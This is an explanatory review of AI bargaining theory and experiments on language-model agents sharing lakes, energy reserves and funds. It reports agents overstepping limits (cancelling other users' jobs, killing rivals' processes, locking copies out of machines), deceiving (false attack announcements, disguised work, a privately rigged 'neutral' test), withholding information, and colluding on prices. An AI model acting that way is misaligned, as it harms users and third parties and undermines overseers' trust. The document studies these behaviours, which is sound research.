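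Distance makes such accidents more likely. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before checking what the other has done. If they are ten light-years apart, each has to wait ten years to find out. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that such disasters are the default outcome, and isn't certain that the problem is big. But an AI might be able to commit itself by altering its code, which is much easier than any way a person can make a binding commitment.

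### Making a failed bargain less destructive

One objection is that a superintelligence would foresee that a race to commit first could end in conflict. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an AI need not rush to commit, because it can refuse to look at its rival's commitment until it has chosen its own. Neither side can then gain by committing first, but they might still make incompatible demands.

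The post therefore proposes punishments that grow with the overlap. Suppose each AI has committed to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then destroys another 0.5% for every 1% by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it. If each had committed to taking 60%, each would end up with only 20%.

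A reader of the post argued that AIs could deter unfair demands by refusing some of them. If an AI accepts a demand for 80% only 60% of the time, its rival gets 48% on average, which is less than an even split. This works if the rival foresees the refusals and cares about its average share. The two sides would still sometimes fight if they disagreed about what was fair.

A few days after the post appeared, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the original argument and said the reader's argument might be better. An AI that normally resists threats would do better to make an exception for rivals that bound themselves without knowing about the exception. Giving in to such a rival avoids a fight and cannot have encouraged the threat. But if AIs reason this way, a rival benefits from blindly binding itself to a large demand, and the race can start again. Another proposal would require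 a delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see the other's demands and withdraw its own.

DiGiovanni favours safe Pareto improvements, which would help even if the AIs never agree on what is fair. These are changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, the AIs could make the same demands as before but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. The simulation would determine the winner without destroying resources as a real war would.

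Surrogate goals are another example. An AI builds a successor that cares slightly more about a new, unimportant goal, such as keeping a particular platinum ball intact, than about the AI's real goals. A rival trying to extort the successor would do best to threaten the ball, and the successor would concede as much as it would have for a threat against its gardens. If the successor refused and the rival carried out the threat, the rival would destroy only the ball.

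An AI that expects a harmless simulated war instead of a real one might demand more than it otherwise would. Its rival therefore has reason to accept the simulation only if it can check that those demands will stay the same. The AIs might also prefer different improvements on war and fail to agree on one. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) constructs strategies that sufficiently transparent agents would plausibly choose on their own, and that guarantee each agent at least its least preferred trade outcome. If two AIs each demanded 60%, each would get at least 40%, which is what it would get by accepting the other's demand. This result depends on assumptions about what the agents believe and how well they can check each other.

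DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use such methods, but worries that an early system or its developers could accidentally rule them out. For example, developers might try to make an AI safer by forbidding it to change its goals without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a war had already killed the humans who could approve it.

His later *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) lets AIs commit to a few constraints early and settle the rest once they know more. They can also block themselves from learning a rival's demands, to show that those demands cannot influence them. This is risky because the rival may do the same. The model doesn't assume that the AIs will reach an equilibrium, so it is better suited to such accidents than most theory on programs that read each other.

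### Rivals that want to burn resources

These remedies apply only to rivals that would rather avoid waste. Fearon made an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, and locust-like values are the extreme case. In *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith says that people often confuse two problems. One is a wasteful race between rivals that have some use for the resources and can bargain to stop racing. The other is a conflict with locusts, which would happily burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, so an agreement not to burn it would deny them what they want.

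Some deals with a locust are still possible. In the race for a system worth 100, each AI burned 20 and won half. A locust that values all burning equally loses nothing by burning its 20, so racing is worth 50 to it, while its rival nets only 30. Both therefore gain if they skip the race and the locust gets between 50 and 70. The rival saves its own fuel, but the locust eventually burns its share. If racing itself were worth another 30 to the locust, it would demand at least 80. The rival would then get at most 20, so it would rather race.

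Neither Carlsmith nor Greenblatt gives a probability that locust-like values will arise. Greenblatt thinks strong forms are unlikely. Carlsmith admits that his example is "a little cheat-sy", since he chose the worst opponent from all possible value systems and real competitors may never turn out that way. But he sees a steady pressure towards such values, because an agent that starts to value power or growth for its own sake may compete slightly better than one that wants them for something else.

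Selection can produce locusts only if aims vary and there are enough generations, as in Hanson's model. Even in a short race, a copying error might delete a patient AI's purpose from one of its probes. The probe would expand just as well without that purpose, so competition would not eliminate the probe.

More directly, someone could deliberately build an AI to maximize growth, or train one so heavily to gain resources that it came to want them for their own sake. A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that the first such systems would probably be only partly locust-like, so people would have to decide what to do about them before the danger was obvious.

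It is also unclear how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight each other, and Carlsmith thinks any mind that can reflect on itself might be conscious. Their world might also be as varied as an ecosystem. He is more doubtful that they would feel pleasure, and he expects kindness to the weak to do badly in the competition. He thinks such a world could plausibly be bad enough that nobody should let the competition run unchecked.

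### The price of keeping them out

Since bargaining can't stop locusts from burning things, Carlsmith's main answer is to prevent them from arising or becoming powerful. That could mean banning their creation or limiting reproduction, space colonization, technology or weapons. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

A power able to enforce such limits everywhere would itself be dangerous. It could become a tyranny or stop growth and learning, and it would also have to prevent harmful competition within its own institutions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that locusts will arise and destroy half of the future's value. Preventing this is worth 5% of that value, so a controlling power with more than a 5% chance of ruining everything would do more harm than good.

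A narrower ban would be less dangerous. One of Carlsmith's listeners suggested allowing all values except those of locusts. The enforcing AIs that Forethought wants to put on every probe could apply this rule if they could recognize a locust. That might be hard, because a locust could pretend to have other plans for its resources. A rule against burning more than a certain share of a star system would be easier to check, and enforcing it wouldn't require knowing what anyone wanted.

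Limits on competition could also leave a civilization unprepared for locusts from elsewhere. Carlsmith accepts that it would lose to them or get caught in an arms race. He thinks there are probably no aliens close enough for this to matter, because life may be very rare. He concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control, at least against locusts, despite its dangers.

### Other disadvantages of good values

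Strategy-stealing can fail against less exotic rivals too. Carlsmith's examples include an AI that refuses to lie or steal, while its competitor does both. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, which only one side would count as a loss. An AI that had to protect fragile humans would have a weakness that a paperclip maximizer lacked. It might also have to use resources to keep its values from drifting, while a rival that didn't care what its successors wanted wouldn't need to. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion.

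An AI with unusual aims would also find fewer allies, however good those aims were. Christiano points out that people can gain influence by preferring to work with those who share their values, and that a majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but not the other way round.

Carefulness could be a disadvantage even if everyone wanted the same kinds of things. An AI that stopped to think about what was worth doing with the galaxies might launch its probes later than one that didn't. Unlike with the locust problem, rivals could negotiate about this, for example by agreeing on a launch date, as long as both wanted more time to think. A rival that was already sure what it wanted would need something in return for waiting.

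None of these disadvantages applies against every opponent. A rival with terrible aims might refuse to lie, or might have something fragile of its own to protect. Carlsmith adds that there is no single ranking of competitors, because a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. An AI known for honesty might even find it easier to make deals. It would lose that advantage if its rivals could prove what their code would do, since nobody would then need to take them at their word.

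## How present AI agents use a shared resource

Researchers cannot observe rival superintelligences, but they have let present AI agents share simulated lakes, energy reserves and disaster funds. The agents are language models that read the rules and the state of the game as text each round, then reply with how much they will take or give. They often ruin the shared resource, though not always because they are trying to get more for themselves.

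### Five agents and a lake

Earlier researchers, including Pérolat and colleagues (2017), studied shared harvests with reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error how much to take. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on the same problem in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of one model share a lake that works like the fish stock described earlier and holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and discuss it. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish do not recover.

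Each agent can sustainably catch 10 tons a month, so agents who keep to that limit can get 120 tons each over a 12-month game. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards.

Piatti and colleagues also wrote versions with a pasture and a polluted river, which use the same arithmetic. Each model played each version five times.

| Model | Games in which the resource lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
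|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| Eight weaker models | 0 of 15 each | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Greed alone doesn't explain the early collapses. If the other four agents hold back, an agent that takes all the remaining fish in the first month gets 60 tons, half of what it would get by holding back all year. An agent might still take everything if it expected the others to. But when Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a catch on their own, with no group to worry about, even the best picked a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived.

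Most of the models apparently could not work out how their catches would affect the lake. In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory with the amount everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. Groups then survived four months longer on average. The agents no longer had to calculate the limit themselves, but all five also had the same target, so some of the improvement may have come from better coordination.

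### Draining a reserve they still needed

A more recent experiment separates selfishness from short-sightedness. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, put four copies of a model in charge of four small electricity producers. Each producer needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and can store a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh. It can make up the difference by drawing on a shared reserve or cutting its demand, and the public grid supplies any remaining shortfall. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full.

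Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going and a warning that heavy use of the reserve could reduce what was available to everyone. The agents had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 played 180 runs of 24 rounds without knowing how long a run would last.

The four agents together needed 11 kWh a night from the reserve. When the reserve could replace at least that much, all three models kept it healthy. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, after an average of 14 to 20 rounds depending on the model. By a rough calculation, the agents could have kept the reserve going if each had used 0.46 kWh less a night, which is under 5% of its demand.

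Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the models with two calculated benchmarks. In the first, a social planner picks one policy for all four producers to maximize total service. In the second, called open access, each producer considers only its own service. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, both benchmarks preserve the reserve at every level of scarcity. With a discount factor of 0.90, the planner still preserves it at the hardest of these levels, but open access drains it about as badly as the models did.

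So four purely selfish agents would have kept the reserve if they had cared enough about later rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the models' over-use self-defeating because the agents that drained the reserve later ran short themselves. In the hardest condition, they needed at least 93% of their backup energy in the second half of the run.

The models' results resemble those of selfish agents with a discount factor between 0.90 and 0.92, but the models may not discount the future at that rate. Poor planning, misunderstanding how the reserve refills, or failing to coordinate could produce the same decline. The benchmarks also assume that the game never ends and that each producer follows a simple fixed policy.

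The result also shows that copies of one AI do not always behave as a single user. These four copies presumably reasoned in similar ways, but each had instructions to look after its own supply, so their aims differed.

### Selfish instructions and larger groups

The effect of greed is clearer when an agent is instructed to be greedy. In one GovSim experiment, four GPT-4o agents shared a resource for three months before a fifth joined that had been told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The resource then lasted the year in 5 of 15 games instead of 8. Sometimes the newcomer took a huge first catch and the others then persuaded it to take less.

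In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and half asked for a selfish one. The programs then played three games for 20 rounds each.

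In the resource game, each player takes either a modest harvest or twice as much. A full stock recovers completely if everyone takes the modest harvest, but disappears for good if everyone takes double. If only one player takes double from a full stock, the next round's stock falls by about 16% in a group of 4, but by only 0.8% in a group of 64. This is the problem of Hardin's pasture, and it gets worse as the group grows.

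Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows where the simulations settled. Welfare is 0% when the players earn the lowest possible total and 100% when they earn the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% | 44% | 81% |
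| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% | 60% | 89% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 82% | 91% |

In small groups, users with cooperative strategies sometimes end up together and do very well, so others copy them. This rarely happens in a group of 64. The exact figures depend on how strongly users prefer to copy high earners, but larger groups remained riskier at the other settings Willis and colleagues tried.

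Some agents failed to coordinate even when their instructions were to help the group. In groups of 64, Gemini's group-minded strategies achieved only about half of the possible welfare in the resource game, while those of Claude and GPT did well at every group size. Gemini's were the least cooperative of the three in all the games. In the common fund game, they typically contributed only if every other player had contributed in the previous round. A single defector was therefore enough to stop them from contributing, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

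### Paying the same at every level of risk

Some agents cooperate regardless of whether it helps. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps their remaining units. If it doesn't, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p.

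If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk of losing everything. The group therefore does best by paying nothing when the risk is below 50%, and by paying exactly the target of 120 when it is above.

The table covers games between copies of one model, at 11 risk levels from 0 to 100%. Four of the five models paid about the same at every level above zero, and four paid even at zero risk, when paying could not help anyone.

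| Model | Average payment per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Gemini, Claude and GPT lost mostly by paying to prevent a catastrophe that was too unlikely to be worth preventing. Grok lost by continuing to pay after the pool was full. Qwen lost because it paid its share for nine rounds and then, in almost every seat, paid nothing in the tenth. Its groups would have reached the target every time if each player had repeated its ninth-round payment.

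Inability to calculate doesn't fully explain this. When asked in separate conversations which strategy paid better on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk. Yet they kept paying the same amount in the game. A risk-averse player might reasonably do this at low risk, but not at zero risk. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude's average payment at zero risk dropped from 18 to 0.3, but it still paid about 20 at 10% risk.

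Cooperation can also be fragile when everyone does exactly their share. Groups made up only of Gemini agents always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because nobody had paid enough to cover the missing last payment. Groups of Claude or Grok agents could cover it because they paid more than their share. A group that took exactly the sustainable catch from a lake would have the same weakness.

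Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents copying whichever model earned more. In a population of six, the agents came to favour Qwen, which tended to contribute less than the others in its group. In a population of 30, they favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its fair share, when the risk was moderate or high. This is compatible with the results of Willis and colleagues, who enlarged the groups themselves, which weakens each member's effect on the outcome. Huynh and colleagues' 30 agents still played in groups of six, and a larger population playing in small groups can favour fair-sharing even if larger groups do not.

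### When agents can talk

Talking helped the agents in GovSim limit over-use. When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four best-performing models, over-use rose by 22%. When the agents could talk, more than half of what they said was negotiation, and in most conversations they agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. The energy producers and the disaster-fund players could not talk to each other.

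Talk had less peaceful results among agents that could also attack each other. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 copies of gpt-5-mini built industry and armies for up to 40 rounds. Both used up a shared biosphere, and if it ran out, everyone lost. The researchers falsely told the agents that green production could restore the biosphere, when nothing could.

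In some runs, each agent could announce whom it planned to attack next. The biosphere ran out in 7% of these runs, compared with 40% of runs without announcements, and the share of the biosphere left at the end was 42%, up from 26%. But attacks were slightly more common with announcements, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%.

About 44% of the announcements were false even when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% were false when it allowed lying. Most false announcements came from agents that didn't carry out a threat or that attacked someone other than the announced target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in no more than about 2% of cases. Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch between words and actions as a lie. This probably overstates deliberate deception, because an agent might change its plans when its neighbours' armies change.

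Seeing how much of the resource was left did not reliably make the agents more careful. With a large starting stock, agents that could see the remaining amount preserved 57% of the stock, compared with 73% for those that couldn't. With a small starting stock, the biosphere ran out in every run, whether or not the agents could see it. These results conflict with the paper's abstract, which says that knowing the current state of the biosphere reduced depletion, but there were only five runs of each kind.

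Blame is hard to assign in this game. The agents competed because the rules rewarded it, and they misjudged the biosphere partly because the researchers had misled them with a false claim. Bhandary and colleagues tested only one model, so their results do not show whether a more capable one would have recognized the claim as false.

### Whether more capable agents hold back more

In the original GovSim experiments, stronger models clearly did better, and newer models may have improved further. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a similar fishery, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When fish were plentiful, the lake lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of games, compared with 53% for the best model in 2024. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figure also covers the pasture and the river, which the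 models found harder. When the lake shrank until it could barely feed everyone, it lasted in only 20% of games.

Rehm also found that longer reasoning helped. In the harshest version, the lake could not feed all five agents, but they could vote on laws. The lake lasted without anyone starving in 1 of 40 games with ordinary reasoning and in 11 of 40 with extended reasoning. In all eleven, however, the agents saved the lake by voting members out, not by each taking less.

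Other experiments found the opposite. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game in which each agent receives 20 tokens and can put some into a common fund. The fund grows by 60% and the members share it equally. Agents can also join a group whose members pay to reward or punish each other. Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason at length before answering, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and GPT-4o 13.7. Two models built to reason at length, o1-preview and o1-mini, contributed 9.2 and 5.4.

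Even these results are mixed. The reasoning model o3-mini contributed more tokens as researchers raised its reasoning setting, from 9.3 at the lowest setting to 12.6 at the highest. But its agents also punished each other more relative to how often they gave rewards, and their average earnings fell.

Differences in incentives may explain part of the disagreement. A far-sighted selfish agent in GovSim should hold back for most of the year if the others do. In the fund game, if all seven agents belong to one group, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so a selfish agent should contribute nothing unless it expects rewards or punishment. Better reasoning could therefore lead the same selfish agent to protect the lake in GovSim but withhold its tokens from the fund.

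This explanation is incomplete. In the energy experiment, restraint would have benefited agents that gave enough weight to later rounds, yet more reasoning helped only one of the three models. With more reasoning, Gemini's reserve went from an average of 46% below the level at which it refills fastest to 10% below. The shortfalls for GPT and Grok did not change significantly.

AI agents may fail to help each other even when they have no incentive to withhold help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gave ten agents tasks that required information held by the others. Agents could share information without losing it or using up anything else, and the prompt told them all to maximize the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks that perfect play would have completed, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79%.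 Across eight models, general ability was almost unrelated to performance.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95% of perfect play, so it could evidently do the tasks. When the system made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. They conclude that o3 was withholding information. They say the same of o3-mini, which reached 17% in the second test, but this is less convincing because o3-mini had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. The large number of automatic requests may partly explain its low score.

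The experiments therefore don't support a general rule that more capable agents show more restraint. Greater ability seems to help when agents fail because they can't work out how much they can safely take. It may not help when they want different things, expect the others to take too much, or don't act on their conclusions. Willis and colleagues and Huynh and colleagues offer little evidence on this because they compared models from different developers rather than weaker and stronger versions of the same model.

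### What short games with fictional stakes leave open

All of these games are short, lasting between 10 and 40 rounds, and models can behave differently with a longer history. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it was shown one past round, but only 25% of the time when it was shown 80. Three other models almost always cooperated, regardless of how many past rounds they were shown. A model that shares a resource in a short game might therefore not keep sharing it over a much longer period.

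Short games can also make agents look more selfish than they are. If agents know when the game ends, it makes sense for them to take more near the end, and Qwen's failure to make its last payment may have been a clumsy version of this. Superintelligences that expected to deal with each other for billions of years would not have that reason to take more.

The stakes are fictional too. A language model doesn't starve when its simulated fisher runs out of fish, and its choices may reflect the role it infers from the prompt. Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them from a lake that could not feed everyone. They voted for their own removal 91% of the time when given a sentence about their duty to the community, but only 2.5% of the time when given one about self-interest. A superintelligence with firm aims of its own would presumably be harder to sway, so these votes are weak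 evidence of what it would do.

The agents may also recognize the problem, since language models were probably trained on many descriptions of the tragedy of the commons. The prompt used by Huynh and colleagues named the type of game. Most of the models still paid at zero risk after the researchers replaced the name and the moral language with neutral wording, but a model could have recognized the game from its rules and numbers, which stayed the same. An agent that repeats the textbook answer in a familiar puzzle might behave differently when the shared resource was not in its training data.

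Many of the groups were copies of a single model, but rival superintelligences from different developers would be different models. A group of copies can settle into a shared habit that looks like cooperation, as the Gemini agents did until a Qwen agent joined them. Most of the models in the 2026 experiments were small and cheap, and Willis and colleagues used low reasoning settings to save money. The developers' strongest models might have done better or worse.

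Like the biosphere, the shared lakes and reserves could refill, which gave agents a reason to hold back that they wouldn't have with an unclaimed star. The software also made cheating difficult. In GovSim, it counted every catch and published the results, so no agent could hide fish or take more than its recorded share. Rivals in space would have to monitor each other's harvests themselves, possibly from light-years away.

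## Which rules and institutions make AI agents cooperate

Most of the agents in those games had no way to make the others hold back, whereas the villagers of Törbel counted cows, fined cheats and could change the rules. Researchers have started to give AI agents similar tools, and some of these greatly increase cooperation.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* compares four such tools in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game with a common fund. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and left the other with nothing. The researchers told six models to maximize their own points. When the models played each game once with no special rules, all except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected.

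With repetition, the same two players meet again and remember what each did. The prompt set an 80% chance of another round after each round. At these payoffs, a threat to defect forever after a single defection deters a selfish player if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

Reputation works on strangers. Players change partners every round, but each can look up how a new partner has behaved.

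A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read beforehand. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. If your opponent has delegated, you get 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out.

A contract requires players to transfer points to each other depending on what they do. Suppose a lone defector has to give 2 of its 3 points to the cooperator. Defecting is then worth 1 point and cooperating is worth 2, whatever the other player does.

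The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then voted on which to use. The table shows scores averaged over the four games, on a scale where 0 is what a player gets if everyone defects and 100 is what it gets if everyone cooperates.

| Model | No special rules | Repetition | Reputation | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 13 | 65 | 20 | 85 | 114 |
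| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 9 | 63 | 28 | 87 | 106 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 59 | 33 | 76 | 83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 9 | 54 | 40 | 58 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 62 | 38 | 86 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | 50 | 34 | 24 | 45 |
| Average | 7 | 59 | 32 | 70 | 80 |

A model can score above 100 with contracts because other players pay it. Claude scored low with contracts partly because it was sometimes too generous. GPT-4o gained the least from mediators. In some games it worked out that delegating to the mediator was best, but chose at random to stay unpredictable.

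The models mostly gave self-interest as the reason for their choices, so these tools don't seem to depend on goodwill. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, since weaker models could vote for a plan they might not have come up with themselves.

In theory, each of the four tools can sustain full cooperation among selfish players who expect enough future rounds. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, as mutual grabbing was in the fish example, and the models reached the cooperative equilibrium more often with some tools than with others. Reputation worked worst. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with those who had no record. Adding information about how a partner's earlier partners had behaved reduced the average from 32 to 23.

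The researchers also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. Without special rules, the average fell from 7 to 2. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to 99 or 100 because users stopped using the models that defected or made mistakes. Two rival superintelligences would have no users choosing between them, so the averages from before the switching are the better comparison.

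*CoopEval* leaves out non-binding talk because agents still gain more by defecting, however much they talk. Yet talk reduced overuse of the lake in GovSim, probably because those agents met every month and could see whether the others had kept their promises.

### Agents that have to discover the rules

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did not tell agents the payoffs, whereas the prompts in *CoopEval* spelled out every one. The agents share a lake and have to learn from experience how much fishing it can sustain. Each agent can punish another at some loss to itself and can see how well some of the others are doing. Every round, the group proposes rules in plain language and votes on one. A run ends when the fish are gone, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

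To find out what made the groups last, Gupta and colleagues removed voting, the ability to see others' success, or both, in tests with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, groups that could only see others' success lasted 18, and groups that could only vote lasted 27. Groups with both lasted about 23 rounds, a figure inferred from the study's overall average. Seeing others' success may have done harm because agents that overfished looked successful for a while, and the rest copied them.

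Voting groups that began with selfish beliefs, such as catching as much as possible while fish were abundant, lasted 38 rounds. This is less surprising given that, in a lake that refilled quickly, some altruistic groups caught so little that a member starved. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds in that lake because they settled on cautious rules and kept them. DeepSeek-R1 groups adjusted their rules as they went and often reached round 50. Ostrom's condition that limits should suit local circumstances rules out limits that are too strict as well as too loose, and these agents had to find the right limit without knowing how the lake worked.

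The evidence on punishment is weaker. Cooperation collapsed faster when Gupta and colleagues removed punishment after 15 rounds, but they ran that test with simple rule-following programs instead of language models.

Rehm let agents write laws that the software then enforced. When fish were plentiful, this raised the share of games in which all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five.

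### One agent for each user

AI agents increasingly work for different people who share something, such as a budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single agent that served everyone. The agents in a team could message each other. The users' requests competed but left room for compromise.

Paliskara and colleagues built four environments. In the first, researchers share a nightly computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers want their changes merged before a software release, but there isn't time to test them all. In the third, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine appointments to fit them in. In the fourth, a group shares a food order or a travel booking. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results in the first three environments as a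 share of the best achievable result.

| Shared resource | One agent per user | One agent for everyone | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Release queue | 81% | 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | Telling agents to book urgent patients the same day |

In the fourth environment, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

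The remedies differed because the teams failed for different reasons. Teams handling the computing budget failed because nobody took charge. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents took any action during the night, compared with only 10% in teams of sixteen. With a lead that ranked jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often took charge without asking. They cancelled or shrank other users' jobs about four to seven times a night. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, but the affected users' jobs lost their places.

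At the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but did not act on it. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents tended to offer a later day rather than move someone's routine appointment. When they were instructed to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what relatives told them, the team's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

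The group orders failed because the ordering agent often placed the order before reading the request. The request was in the agent's messages in at least 94% of cases, but the agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order made no difference. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 got 73% of previously failed orders right, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the block.

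Ostrom also found that the rules that worked varied from place to place. But her villagers developed their own rules over generations, while here the researchers identified each problem and supplied the solution. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a system that forms on its own may have no leader.

The single agent resembles the joint successor that two superintelligences might build to pursue both their aims. Its better results suggest that merging can prevent waste even when nobody is greedy. However, these users had no reason to distrust the single agent or to fight over how much weight it gave each user.

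### Groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with the company's own Claude models. Several failures came from the agents being too alike, since similarity protects a shared resource only if all the agents choose restraint. In one experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They flooded the system with up to 30 requests a second, and in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment.

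Some agents avoided conflict by dividing things up. When groups of up to 80 agents built a computer game together, the older models' changes to the code often clashed. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files, an arrangement that roughly matches Hardin's idea of private property. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a market where Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees. The agents traded well, and fell short mainly because they didn't know enough about what their users liked to read.

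Sharing was much harder when only one agent could achieve its goal. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon treated the others' interference as deliberate. They wrote programs that kept killing their rivals' work, disguised their own work, and locked each other out of the machine.

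Most of these conflicts between copies of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still going after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to test whose version performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. The agent working in the language Rust had privately looked for a test that would seem neutral but it was likely to win.

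Nobody enforced that agreement, so Fearon's point that rivals can settle an indivisible prize by a lottery or something similar holds for at least some current agents. But the losers gave up only a task that a user had assigned them, whereas a superintelligence that lost a contest for a star would give up something it wanted for itself. The losers could also ask a human to step in.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

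In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Economists call this collusion, and it is cooperation in the same sense as leaving fish in the lake. Suppose four sellers buy an item for 10, and 100 customers a month will each pay up to 20 for it. If all four charge 20, each makes 250 a month. A seller who charges slightly less takes every customer and makes nearly 1,000, but only once, because the price war that follows leaves no profit for anyone. Keeping prices high is therefore worthwhile if the monthly discount factor is at least 0.75. As in the fishing example, cooperation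 is easier when the participants are patient and few. Customers pay 1,000 a month more than they would if the sellers competed.

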